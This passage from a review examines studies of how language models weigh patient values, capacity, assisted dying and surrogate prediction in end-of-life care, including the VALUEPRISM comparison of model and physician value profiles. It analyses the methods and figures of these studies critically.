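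Hospitals often fail to follow patients' stated wishes. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed preferences for end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. A model that reliably followed a patient's stated values could improve on some current practice.

### Tests on refusal, capacity and assisted dying

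For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Vamshi Mugu and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic wrote 44 short cases about patient autonomy, each ending in a yes-or-no question. In one, a 79-year-old man with a previous heart attack has chest pain. His wife has called an ambulance, but he refuses treatment. He is in distress but fully oriented, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital. Thirteen of the cases concerned treatment refusal or patients' preferences, and the others covered subjects such as confidentiality and consent for children.

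The reference standard was the majority answer of five physicians. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5, all from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The physicians largely agreed with one another (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73). But the models often disagreed with the physicians, so comparing the models only with each other would have been falsely reassuring. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer in 27 cases (kappa 0.32), Llama in 26 (0.14) and Gemini in 22, which was no better than chance.

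The researchers then revised the prompts until the results stopped improving. Agreement rose to 39 of 44 cases for GPT-4o, 40 for Llama and 38 for Gemini, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.82. But they measured the improvement on the same cases they had used to revise the prompts, so it may not carry over to new ones.

One of their examples shows how revising a question could give away the answer. A nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, and her teacher brings her to hospital, where she needs non-urgent surgery. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini said yes, because surgery was in her best interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini said no. The case was testing whether the model would notice the missing parental consent, but the new wording pointed to it, and a doctor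 who knew to ask about consent would hardly have needed the model's answer.

Before following a refusal, doctors have to establish that the patient has the capacity to make it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* compared models with interdisciplinary medical boards on a related legal question and found substantial agreement. The models did worse in borderline cases, where the assessor had to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough and where a second opinion would be most useful.

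Researchers have paid much less attention to assisted dying. Tests of models usually include it only as one item in a general collection of moral dilemmas. In an item from *MoralChoice* (2023), a family asks a doctor to euthanise a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. *MoralChoice* classes the item as high-ambiguity, but *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), a study of steering models towards good or harmful behaviour, labels refusal as the "good action". The item does not mention any request from the patient, so a doctor who supports euthanasia for patients who ask for it could consistently refuse here. The answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's position on assisted dying.

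*Morality is Contextual* (2025) draws on the same collection and includes euthanasia among six types of action, each with 50 scenarios. The researchers chose ambiguous dilemmas because judgements of them depend on context. A clinical test would have to vary that context by changing who makes the request, whether it persists, how long the patient has to live and what the local law allows.

Models can also go wrong by assuming what a patient wants. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested GPT-4o on questions designed to provoke biased answers, and a substantial proportion of its responses were biased. The bias appeared in answers about advance care planning and where patients would prefer to die, and it occurred across ethnicity, age and diagnosis. The rate would presumably be lower for ordinary questions, but a model that infers a dying patient's wishes from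 her ethnicity is not following her values, even if it describes its advice as tailored to her.

### Do recommendations change with the patient's values?

In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), Nolan, Balch and colleagues reported an early test of whether models could use a record of an incapacitated patient's values. They invented 50 patients who needed an imminent decision about a critical care treatment and gave each one five different value profiles, which took the form of numerical rankings, written questionnaires or short narratives. The models had to identify the treatment under consideration, which they did correctly for 44 of the 50 patients, and then make a recommendation.

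Three experts rated the recommendations on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.92 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Scores were highest when the values were presented as a short narrative. This is encouraging because families are more likely to tell a story about the patient than to rank their priorities from one to ten.

But an average rating does not show whether the models responded to the patient's values. If most of the profiles for a patient were compatible with continuing ventilation, a model could recommend it every time and still score well. The better test is to change only the patient's values and measure how much the recommendation changes.

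*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on two vignettes drawn from notes on low-income American patients. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Neither vignette was about stopping life support, so the study is relevant to end-of-life care only indirectly, through the kind of preferences it tested.

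Each vignette ended with one of 13 statements. One said the patient had stated no preferences, and the other 12 were pairs of opposite positions on six subjects: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. For example, one patient said quality of life mattered more than length of life, while another wanted to live as long as possible even if the side effects were severe. Each of the four models was tested once on every combination of the two vignettes and 13 statements, for a total of 104 trials.

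The models made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu compared each rating with the same model's rating when the patient had stated no preferences:

sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

The divisor is 4 because a rating on a five-point scale can change by at most 4 points. If a model's rating falls from 3 to 2 when the patient puts quality of life first, its sensitivity to that statement is 1/4, or 25%. Basu also predicted which way eight of the statements would move the rating and counted how often the predictions were right. The shifts in points below are calculated from the sensitivity scores.

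| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift (points) | Average shift (% of possible range) | Statements that moved the rating as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 27 | 8 of 8 |

The paper's text also describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum. This conflicts with its own sensitivity scores and seems to come from dividing by four twice.

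Every model reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial that stated any. Basu contrasts this with the modest shifts in the models' advice, and warns that a clinician could be reassured by an acknowledgement that made little difference to the advice. The warning is sensible, but the acknowledgement is weak evidence in itself, because the prompt told the models to integrate the patient's values explicitly and to fill in a true-or-false field on whether they had done so.

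It is also hard to know how large the shifts should have been. Four of the 12 statements, such as a request to hear all the options, had no predicted effect on how aggressive the treatment should be, but they still counted towards the average. Claude and Gemini started from a rating of 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower it by one point at most. A rating that stayed the same also counted as a failure to move in the predicted direction, so Gemini's five out of eight doesn't mean it went against the patient three times. If a patient says cost is no concern, for instance, it may be right to leave a good recommendation unchanged.

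The differences between models are more worrying. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its own advice 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude or Gemini rated theirs. No model shifted that much on average in response to patients' statements, and even the statements about risk, which had the largest effect, moved the ratings by only about 1.2 points on average. On these figures, a doctor's choice of model could affect the advice more than what the patient says she wants.

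However, the models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked the ratings. GPT-5.2 might give a 3 to a treatment that Claude would give a 2. A model could also change its recommendation from a drug to physiotherapy, for example, and give both the same rating. Basu describes the study as a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 vignettes and a panel of clinicians who do not know which model wrote which answer.

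Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the cardiology vignette, and none gave a statistically significant improvement. Without these changes, the model's rating moved in the predicted direction for four of the eight statements. Scoring each treatment option against several criteria raised this to five, as did making the model report its default values first. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its sensitivity. Giving it examples, including one that linked a priority on quality of life to less aggressive care, produced larger shifts but did not increase the number in the predicted direction.

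One of the six had a second prompt review the recommendation as an ethics auditor. This could not have changed the recommendation, because the auditor's comments never went back to the model for a revision. Its lack of effect is therefore no evidence against having one model check another's advice.

### How much weight do intensivists give to the patient's values?

Patients' values strongly influenced intensive care doctors' decisions in a Dutch experiment. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, asked 36 intensivists and trainees at two Amsterdam hospitals to decide, in 25 hypothetical cases, whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it. The cases varied in 12 factors, including age, frailty, expected damage to various organs, and whether the patient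 or family would probably find the expected disabilities acceptable.

Despite its name, the resulting system is not a language model. It is a regression that estimates how much each factor affected the doctors' choices. The factors add up to a score *U* for continuing and another for a trial, while withdrawal has a score of 0. The share of doctors expected to choose to continue is:

P(continue) = exp(*U*<sub>continue</sub>) / [exp(*U*<sub>continue</sub>) + exp(*U*<sub>trial</sub>) + 1]

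A hypothetical patient is 70 years old and no longer improving. She is mildly frail, had a life expectancy of more than five years before this illness, and is suffering only to a limited degree. If she survives, she will probably have mild to moderate heart, lung and neurological problems. The published coefficients give the following predictions for her.

| Patient's or family's view of the expected disabilities | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
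|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Changing only the patient's values raises the predicted share of doctors who would withdraw treatment from 9% to 55%. If she were 85 instead of 70 and might still find the disabilities acceptable, the share would rise to 29%. Age was still the most important factor overall, because it varied from 40 to 85 while the patient's values had only two settings.

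These two studies cannot show whether intensivists respond to values more than language models do, because their cases and outcome measures differed. The Dutch cases stated directly whether the patient could accept the likely outcome, while Basu's patients made general remarks about their priorities. The Dutch study recorded intensivists' decisions, and Basu's recorded the models' self-assigned ratings. Giving language models the Dutch cases, with the same three options, would allow a proper comparison.

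An advantage of the Dutch system is that a doctor can see how much each factor contributes to the prediction, whereas with a language model researchers have to infer this from its answers to many cases. But the regression can use only 12 factors, which do not include the diagnosis. It also predicts what colleagues would do, which may not be what the patient would want. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system could reinforce majority opinion, and they note that in similar experiments the general public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. To reduce the pressure to conform, the system does not recommend a choice but displays the percentage of intensivists who would make each one.

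### Advising patients and explaining decisions to families

Most of these tests use invented patients. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 189 real patients with advanced cancer who had come to an emergency department. Each patient read structured advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. The researchers then measured how much the patients' scores on a scale of care preferences changed.

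The trial tested whether the models' advice was at most 1.7 points less effective than the clinician's. The change was 0.35 points greater with ChatGPT than with the clinician (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.94) and 0.10 points smaller with DeepSeek (−0.75 to 0.56), so both models met this standard easily. Their texts also scored higher for readability. The results show no significant difference in patient satisfaction, although the paper's conclusion states that patients were more satisfied with the models' advice.

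Whether passing this test is good depends on why the patients changed their minds. Correcting false hopes about CPR would help them choose in line with their values, but advice that steered everyone in one direction could produce an equally large change. The trial shows that a model's text can influence seriously ill patients about as much as a clinician's, which makes it more important to know which values the text favours.

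*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese study of how well a model explains intensive care to patients and families. It did not test treatment decisions. The three scenarios were septic shock, respiratory failure in a patient with cancer, and the aftermath of a cardiac arrest, each with five questions from the patient or family. One intensivist answered every question unaided, GPT-5 answered every question alone, and a different intensivist revised a GPT-5 draft of each answer. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

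| Median rating | Physician alone | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 draft revised by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, rated by professionals | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy, rated by professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, rated by others | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The revised drafts scored significantly higher than both alternatives on all three measures, and adjusting for length made little difference. This does not establish that GPT-5 was responsible, because any text may improve when a second author revises it, and the study did not test physicians revising each other's drafts. Different physicians also wrote the unaided and revised answers. The raters agreed little, especially about medical validity, where the intraclass correlation was 0.12. None of them was a certified intensivist or a relative of a patient in the scenarios.

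A kind and clear explanation helps a family deciding whether to stop treatment, but it can also make a poor recommendation more persuasive. The study does not show whether the better-rated explanations would have led families to choose what the patient wanted.

### Predicting what a silent patient would have chosen

Earp and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the case of a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue, which is the question substituted judgment has to answer.

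Surrogates predict patients' wishes correctly only about 66% of the time, according to a systematic review cited in *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, compared with about 50% for random guessing between two options. Earp and colleagues report that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when the medically indicated treatment is unclear. One possible reason is that people project their own wishes onto their relatives. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found that 153 people in romantic relationships predicted their partners would make end-of-life decisions similar to their own.

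Researchers first proposed a patient preference predictor nearly two decades ago. They would survey the public about hypothetical treatments and use the results to predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age and sex. Critics objected that autonomy involves a patient's own values and reasons, which statistics about her age group cannot supply. In the case above, most young women might say they would refuse tube feeding, and the prediction would then be wrong for this woman, who would have wanted it.

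Earp and colleagues instead propose a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient herself, which could include emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions, recorded conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires about her values. Relatives' answers could fill gaps. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how strongly she would want it, and how involved she would want her family to be. Surrogates would normally use its prediction alongside what they know, and would keep any legal authority they have.

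Nobody had built a preference predictor from a language model trained on personal writing when the idea was proposed. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the nearest published test. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, not a language model or personal writing, to predict whether each person would want CPR. One version used demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added more detail about individual preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

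That is about five more correct predictions per hundred patients than the 66% average for surrogates, although the comparison with participants' own partners is fairer because it covers the same people and the same question. Accuracy also depends on how much people's wishes vary. If 70% of a population wanted CPR, a program that always predicted yes would be right 70% of the time using no information about individual patients, but wrong about everyone who wanted to refuse it. A predictor meant to respect patients with unusual wishes should be judged on how well it identifies those patients.

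Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who worked on the Swiss predictor, raise a related concern about the personalised predictor: even after fine-tuning, a language model could revert to the views most common in its original training data. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply by Earp and colleagues to their critics, treats this as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the personal material affects the model. Basu's results give the concern some support, since the models' defaults differed from one another by more than patients' statements usually moved them. But those models had only a sentence about the patient, and fine-tuning on years of a patient's writing might have a larger effect.

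Checking the predictions is difficult because an incapacitated patient cannot confirm them. Earp and colleagues would ask people who still have capacity what they would choose in detailed hypothetical situations, then compare their answers with the predictions of the model and of their relatives. This compares the model with relatives fairly, but it measures agreement with hypothetical choices, which may be poorly informed. A system trained on the wishes of people who overestimate survival after CPR could predict those wishes accurately and still recommend CPR for someone who would have refused it if she had known the odds.

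A patient's wishes can also change after an injury. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025) gives the example of a young person who says she would not want to live if she lost her legs. Some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. A model trained on what she wrote before the injury would miss such a change in her wishes, but so would her advance directive and probably her family.

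Other critics argue that a model cannot understand why a patient holds her values. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates don't always understand either. If a woman told her brother last month that she would refuse a ventilator, he can report this correctly without knowing her reasons. The reply works for a clear statement like hers, but it is less convincing when the model has to extrapolate from emails about other subjects, because whether the extrapolation is sound depends on her reasons. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could cite its evidence, such as an old email about a friend's father who had a stroke, so the family could judge whether it is relevant.

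Social media posts often present a curated version of someone's life, though Earp and colleagues point out that people may also present themselves favourably when they discuss their wishes with a doctor. Using private messages raises questions about consent. Earp and colleagues would ideally get permission before the patient loses capacity, let her exclude any source, and run the model on local computers so that her data need not go to a company. These safeguards depend on planning ahead, but the patients who most need a predictor are those who did not plan. For them, Earp and colleagues consider options such as a surrogate's consent or using only public information, which may make the predictions less accurate.

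How accurate the predictor has to be is also in dispute. Earp and colleagues originally wrote that it need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Critics replied that a small gain would not justify the cost, the privacy risks and the work of training clinicians. Earp and colleagues now concede that the case is strongest if the gain is substantial. They add that even a predictor no more accurate than a relative could help patients with no relative to speak for them, and could relieve some of surrogates' distress at feeling solely responsible. The first argument seems better, because a family that disagrees with the prediction might feel worse.

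In interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that 21 supported using tools that predict a patient's preferences. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than her wishes. Many interviewees wanted surrogates to have the final say, and some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

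Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted such a predictor by late 2025. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to ethical or technical problems. In their view, researchers have been building elaborate substitutes for advance directives, which give a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available and the people involved. But after a severe brain injury, the prognosis may change over days, and the family and doctors have to reconsider the decision as it does. A single prediction that a patient would refuse life support does not show whether she would have accepted another week of it.

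The bioethicists Ballantyne and Style propose that a personalised model draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, which would avoid several of these problems. The patient could correct the model's mistakes, discuss the draft with her family and decide whether to sign it. The model would save her some of the work of writing it, and the document would record her own decision instead of a prediction made after she could no longer object.

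## Do models decide as clinicians do?

Language models agree with one another on ethical questions more often than physicians do. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, now of historical interest, that put multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and 12 physicians. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, while the physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time.

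The researchers had each model write ethically ambiguous questions on 52 topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual, for a total of 1,248. Every model then answered all of them, and the physicians, who came from various specialties and countries, answered a random tenth. The 76.8% figure covers only questions that another model wrote, but models trained on similar text may still find one another's questions easier to read than doctors do. Agreement was lowest on placebo controls (55.6%) and highest on expert witnesses (93.1%). On assisted suicide and euthanasia, it was 63.9%.

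Soffer and colleagues suggest that this consistency could make models useful as consultants in ambiguous cases. But the models did not always agree, even on basic matters. When a Jehovah's Witness refused blood, some answers were to respect the refusal and others were to turn to outside authorities such as the courts, as the Madrid hospital did with Pindo Mulla. The physicians agreed with the models about as often as with one another, but the models agreed with one another more often.

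Isaac Kohane got a similar result using himself as the only expert. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), he chose which patient to prioritise in 200 pairs of simulated cases and compared his choices with those of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. The models matched him well on straightforward cases and much less often on ambiguous ones. Another doctor would probably have shown the same pattern, so counting matches cannot show whether a model weighs values differently from doctors or just disagrees with them case by case, as doctors do with one another.

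### How VALUEPRISM builds its cases

Chandak and colleagues wrote their 50 dilemmas for VALUEPRISM, a tool for inferring priorities from choices. It also includes a statistical method for estimating how much weight someone gives each of the four principles in their decisions.

GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, starting from conflicts described in the medical literature. After automated checks for duplicates and plausibility, the researchers sent 110 drafts to physicians. One physician could approve, edit or reject a draft, and a second then approved or rejected it without knowing the first one's verdict. The physicians rejected 60 drafts. In some, the answer depended on clinical evidence, and in others it depended on the patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority. They edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, often heavily.

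One case concerns a girl born at 25 weeks who is still on a ventilator two days later, with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, perhaps with severe disability. The choice today is between placing a new central line with continuous sedation and removing the breathing tube and giving comfort care. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, several clinicians think it is disproportionate, and the law and hospital policy allow either option.

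Each option in a case has a tag for each principle: +1 if the option promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. The researchers required every case to involve a trade-off, so neither option could be better on all the principles at stake. Nobody who answered the cases saw the tags.

The 25 US physicians answered between January and June 2026. Twelve models answered each case ten times in January 2026. They were instructed to respond as an experienced physician advising a patient and to recommend one of the two options. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the choice from each answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of these extractions and agreed with all of them.

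### From choices to a value profile

For each principle, the method subtracts option 2's tag from option 1's to get a difference *d*. It then finds the weights *w* that best predict a respondent's choices across all 50 cases:

log odds of choosing option 1 = *w*<sub>A</sub>*d*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*d*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>*d*<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>*d*<sub>J</sub>

The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. In an invented example, a doctor must decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against her will (option 1) or let her leave (option 2).

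| Principle | Option 1 | Option 2 | Difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Violates (−1) | Neutral (0) | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Beneficence | Promotes (+1) | Neutral (0) | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Nonmaleficence | Neutral (0) | Violates (−1) | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Justice | Neutral (0) | Promotes (+1) | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The products add up to −0.4, and log odds of −0.4 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>0.4</sup>), or about 40%. A doctor with these weights would be somewhat more likely than not to let the patient leave. The method does the reverse and estimates the weights from the choices.

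The last step converts the weights into a value profile, in which the four principles have shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = exp(*w* / 0.262) / sum of exp(*w* / 0.262) over all four principles

Chandak and colleagues chose 0.262 by simulating 500 decision-makers with known priorities and finding the number that recovered those priorities most accurately. With the invented weights, autonomy gets 76%, beneficence 11%, nonmaleficence 8% and justice 5%. Dividing each weight by the total would have given autonomy 50%, so the shares make modest differences in weight look large.

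### What the physicians and models chose

The models rarely changed their answers to the same case. Eleven of the 12 had a median entropy of zero, compared with 0.855 for the physician panel. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases.

To test whether this consistency depended on the exact wording, the researchers rewrote the value-laden sentences in each case for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, fewer than 9% of answers departed from the model's usual choice, even when nearly all the words in those sentences had changed. The rate was 3% when the researchers repeated the original text, and 23% when they reversed the meaning of a sentence, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment. The models therefore responded more to meaning than to wording. But physicians did not answer the reversed cases, so there is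 no way to tell whether the models should have changed their recommendations more often.

The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. The average correlation between a model's entropy and the panel's was −0.005. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the models' entropies were close to zero, which left little variation to correlate with the panel's.

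*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that six leading models correctly advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases, but did much worse where medical guidance is disputed. For small thyroid nodules found by chance, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of responses. That figure pools different models, whose rates of recommending unnecessary tests ranged from under 10% to 80%. Models can disagree with one another about a contested test even if each gives the same advice every time.

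The table gives the value profiles from VALUEPRISM in percentages. The last column shows how far each model's profile is from the panel's, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician panel | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 | – |
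| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 24.1 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 0.094 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1 | 51.9 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1 | 66.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 | 0.128 |
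| Kimi K2 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8 | 16.1 | 32.0 | 39.1 | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 40.3 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 0.176 |

Individual physicians also differ from the panel, and 95% of their distances from it were below 0.147. Eight of the twelve models were also below 0.147. The other four (Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with the panel's 43.7%.

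Chandak and colleagues emphasise that most models fell within the physicians' range, but that range is wide. If the models had varied as the physicians did, about one in 20 would have fallen outside it, and four of the 12 did. The distance measure also doesn't capture direction. Physicians differed from the panel in various directions, while every model gave autonomy less weight than the panel did. Twelve of the 25 physicians put autonomy first, and no model did. Six models gave it less weight than any physician did, but two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, counted as within the range.

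The shares exaggerate how differently the models would behave, though. GPT-5.2's profile gives beneficence 11 times the share of autonomy, which under the formula corresponds to a difference in weight of about 0.63. If one option promoted only autonomy and the other only beneficence, GPT-5.2 would be expected to choose autonomy about 35% of the time and the panel about 53%. That difference is still substantial, but much smaller than the one between their autonomy shares of 6.1% and 43.7%.

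GPT-5.2 gives nearly the same answer each time it is given a particular case, so the 35% must mean that it usually favors autonomy in about a third of such cases and beneficence in the rest. The tags cannot explain which cases get which answer. A value profile therefore describes a tendency across cases, and the details of each case still strongly affect the decision.

This may also explain why models can differ in their profiles but agree in their choices. Chandak and colleagues found that the models' profiles were about as diverse as the physicians'. The average distance between pairs was 0.100 for models and 0.114 for physicians, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet any two models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, compared with 38% to 82% for two physicians and 28% to 76% for a model and a physician. The models apparently share something that the four principles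 do not capture.

### Would one physician be just as consistent?

The models' entropy measures how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question ten times, while the panel's entropy measures how much 25 physicians differ from one another. If 18 physicians would always continue the newborn's treatment and seven would always stop it, each physician would have an entropy of zero, but the panel's would still be 0.855. A fair comparison would ask each physician the same question ten times, but Chandak and colleagues asked only once.

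The nearest evidence comes from members of the public. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and their details to make the repeated cases harder to recognise. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On three cases where between 53% and 72% of the group agreed, the average participant gave their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time.

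Someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time has an entropy of about 0.56. The participants' average would have been lower, because some never changed their answers. The group's entropy on the same cases was between 0.86 and 1. If physicians are similar, one physician asked ten times would look much steadier than the panel, but probably not as steady as most of the models. Physicians might be steadier than the public because of their training, or less steady because VALUEPRISM's cases are more complicated.

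Participants were more than 99% consistent on cases where nearly everyone agreed, so they wavered most on cases that divided the group. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that they found the decisions difficult, not that they were inattentive. The models' consistency did not vary in this way with disagreement among physicians. This seems a better reason than low entropy alone to think that models differ from people, although the models' answers varied little.

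Wavering also makes physicians look more divided than they are. The panel's kappa of 0.244 corresponds to about 62% agreement if both options are equally popular overall. If every physician departed from their usual answer 13% of the time, two physicians' usual answers would match about 72% of the time. On that rough estimate, wavering would account for about a quarter of the panel's disagreement. The comparison with models is uneven because Chandak and colleagues used each model's most frequent answer out of ten, which removes most of its wavering.

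Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, more often in harder cases. Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, and others seemed to vary at random. A physician's new answer reflects her values better than her old one if she changed it after reflection, but not if she changed it because she was tired.

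### How reliable are the profiles?

The profiles depend on the tags, and physicians often disagree about those. Eight physicians tagged the options again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed 59% of the time on average. Most disagreements were about whether a principle was involved at all. In the newborn's case, for instance, one physician might say that following the parents' wishes promotes autonomy, and another that a newborn has no autonomy to promote. All eight had helped to write or approve the cases, so outsiders might agree even less.

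Chandak and colleagues then recalculated the profiles using the new tags. They replaced an original tag only if most of the physicians who re-tagged it chose a different one, so just 38 of the 400 tags changed. Even so, the top principle changed for six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 puts avoiding harm first.

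The models' distances from the physician panel were more stable. In 59 of the 66 pairs of models, the model closer to the panel under the old tags was also closer under the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest.

The physician panel is a weaker point of reference than its single row in the table suggests. Chandak and colleagues recruited physicians directly, mainly from academic medical centres, and asked for about an hour of unpaid work. Physicians who agree to that may be unusually interested in ethics. The results also depend on the statistical method. A second statistical model, which estimates each physician's weights and the group's together, raised autonomy's share from 43.7% to 55.8% for the same 25 physicians. Under it, eight of the 12 language models, rather than four, had a probability above 85% of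 being outside the physicians' range. Part of the reason is that it had ten answers per case from each language model and only one from each physician, which made the physicians look more alike.

The unequal number of answers also affects the test of whether a respondent has any priorities. Ten of the 12 models had weights that differed significantly from one another, compared with 11 of the 25 physicians. But the test counts a model's ten answers to a case as separate pieces of evidence, even when they are all the same. If a physician had given each of her answers ten times, her test statistic would have been ten times as large. The models are therefore not necessarily more committed to their priorities than the physicians.

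Profiles also change between versions. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-5.6 Sol. Beneficence still had the largest share, at 68.7%. Autonomy's share had roughly doubled since GPT-5.2, to 12.0%, while justice's had fallen from 14.2% to 5.9%. The model's distance from the panel was 0.141, just within the physicians' range. The usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases.

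### Why did the rare-disease study find justice first?

Zhao and colleagues found that all 11 models in their study of rare diseases chose justice more often than any other principle. In VALUEPRISM, only three of the 12 models put justice first. The two teams share four members and used the same framework for tagging options, so the difference probably comes from the cases, the models and how the researchers measured priorities.

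The two studies differ most in their cases. The rare-disease vignettes were mostly committee decisions, often about an expensive therapy. In VALUEPRISM, autonomy conflicted with nonmaleficence in 28 of the 50 cases, the most common conflict. Justice conflicted with autonomy in 17 and with nonmaleficence in 12. The prompt also told the models that they were physicians advising their own patient, a role that calls for less attention to fairness than a committee's.

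The models also differed. Zhao and colleagues tested mostly older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, and the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the weight a model gives to justice can shift between versions. Still, a DeepSeek model had the highest score for justice in VALUEPRISM and tied for the highest in the rare-disease study.

The two scores are hard to compare directly. Zhao and colleagues reported win rates of 57% to 70% for justice. Under VALUEPRISM's formula, a principle chosen over another 65% of the time gets 11 times the other's share, so the same preference would look much stronger in VALUEPRISM than in Zhao and colleagues' study.

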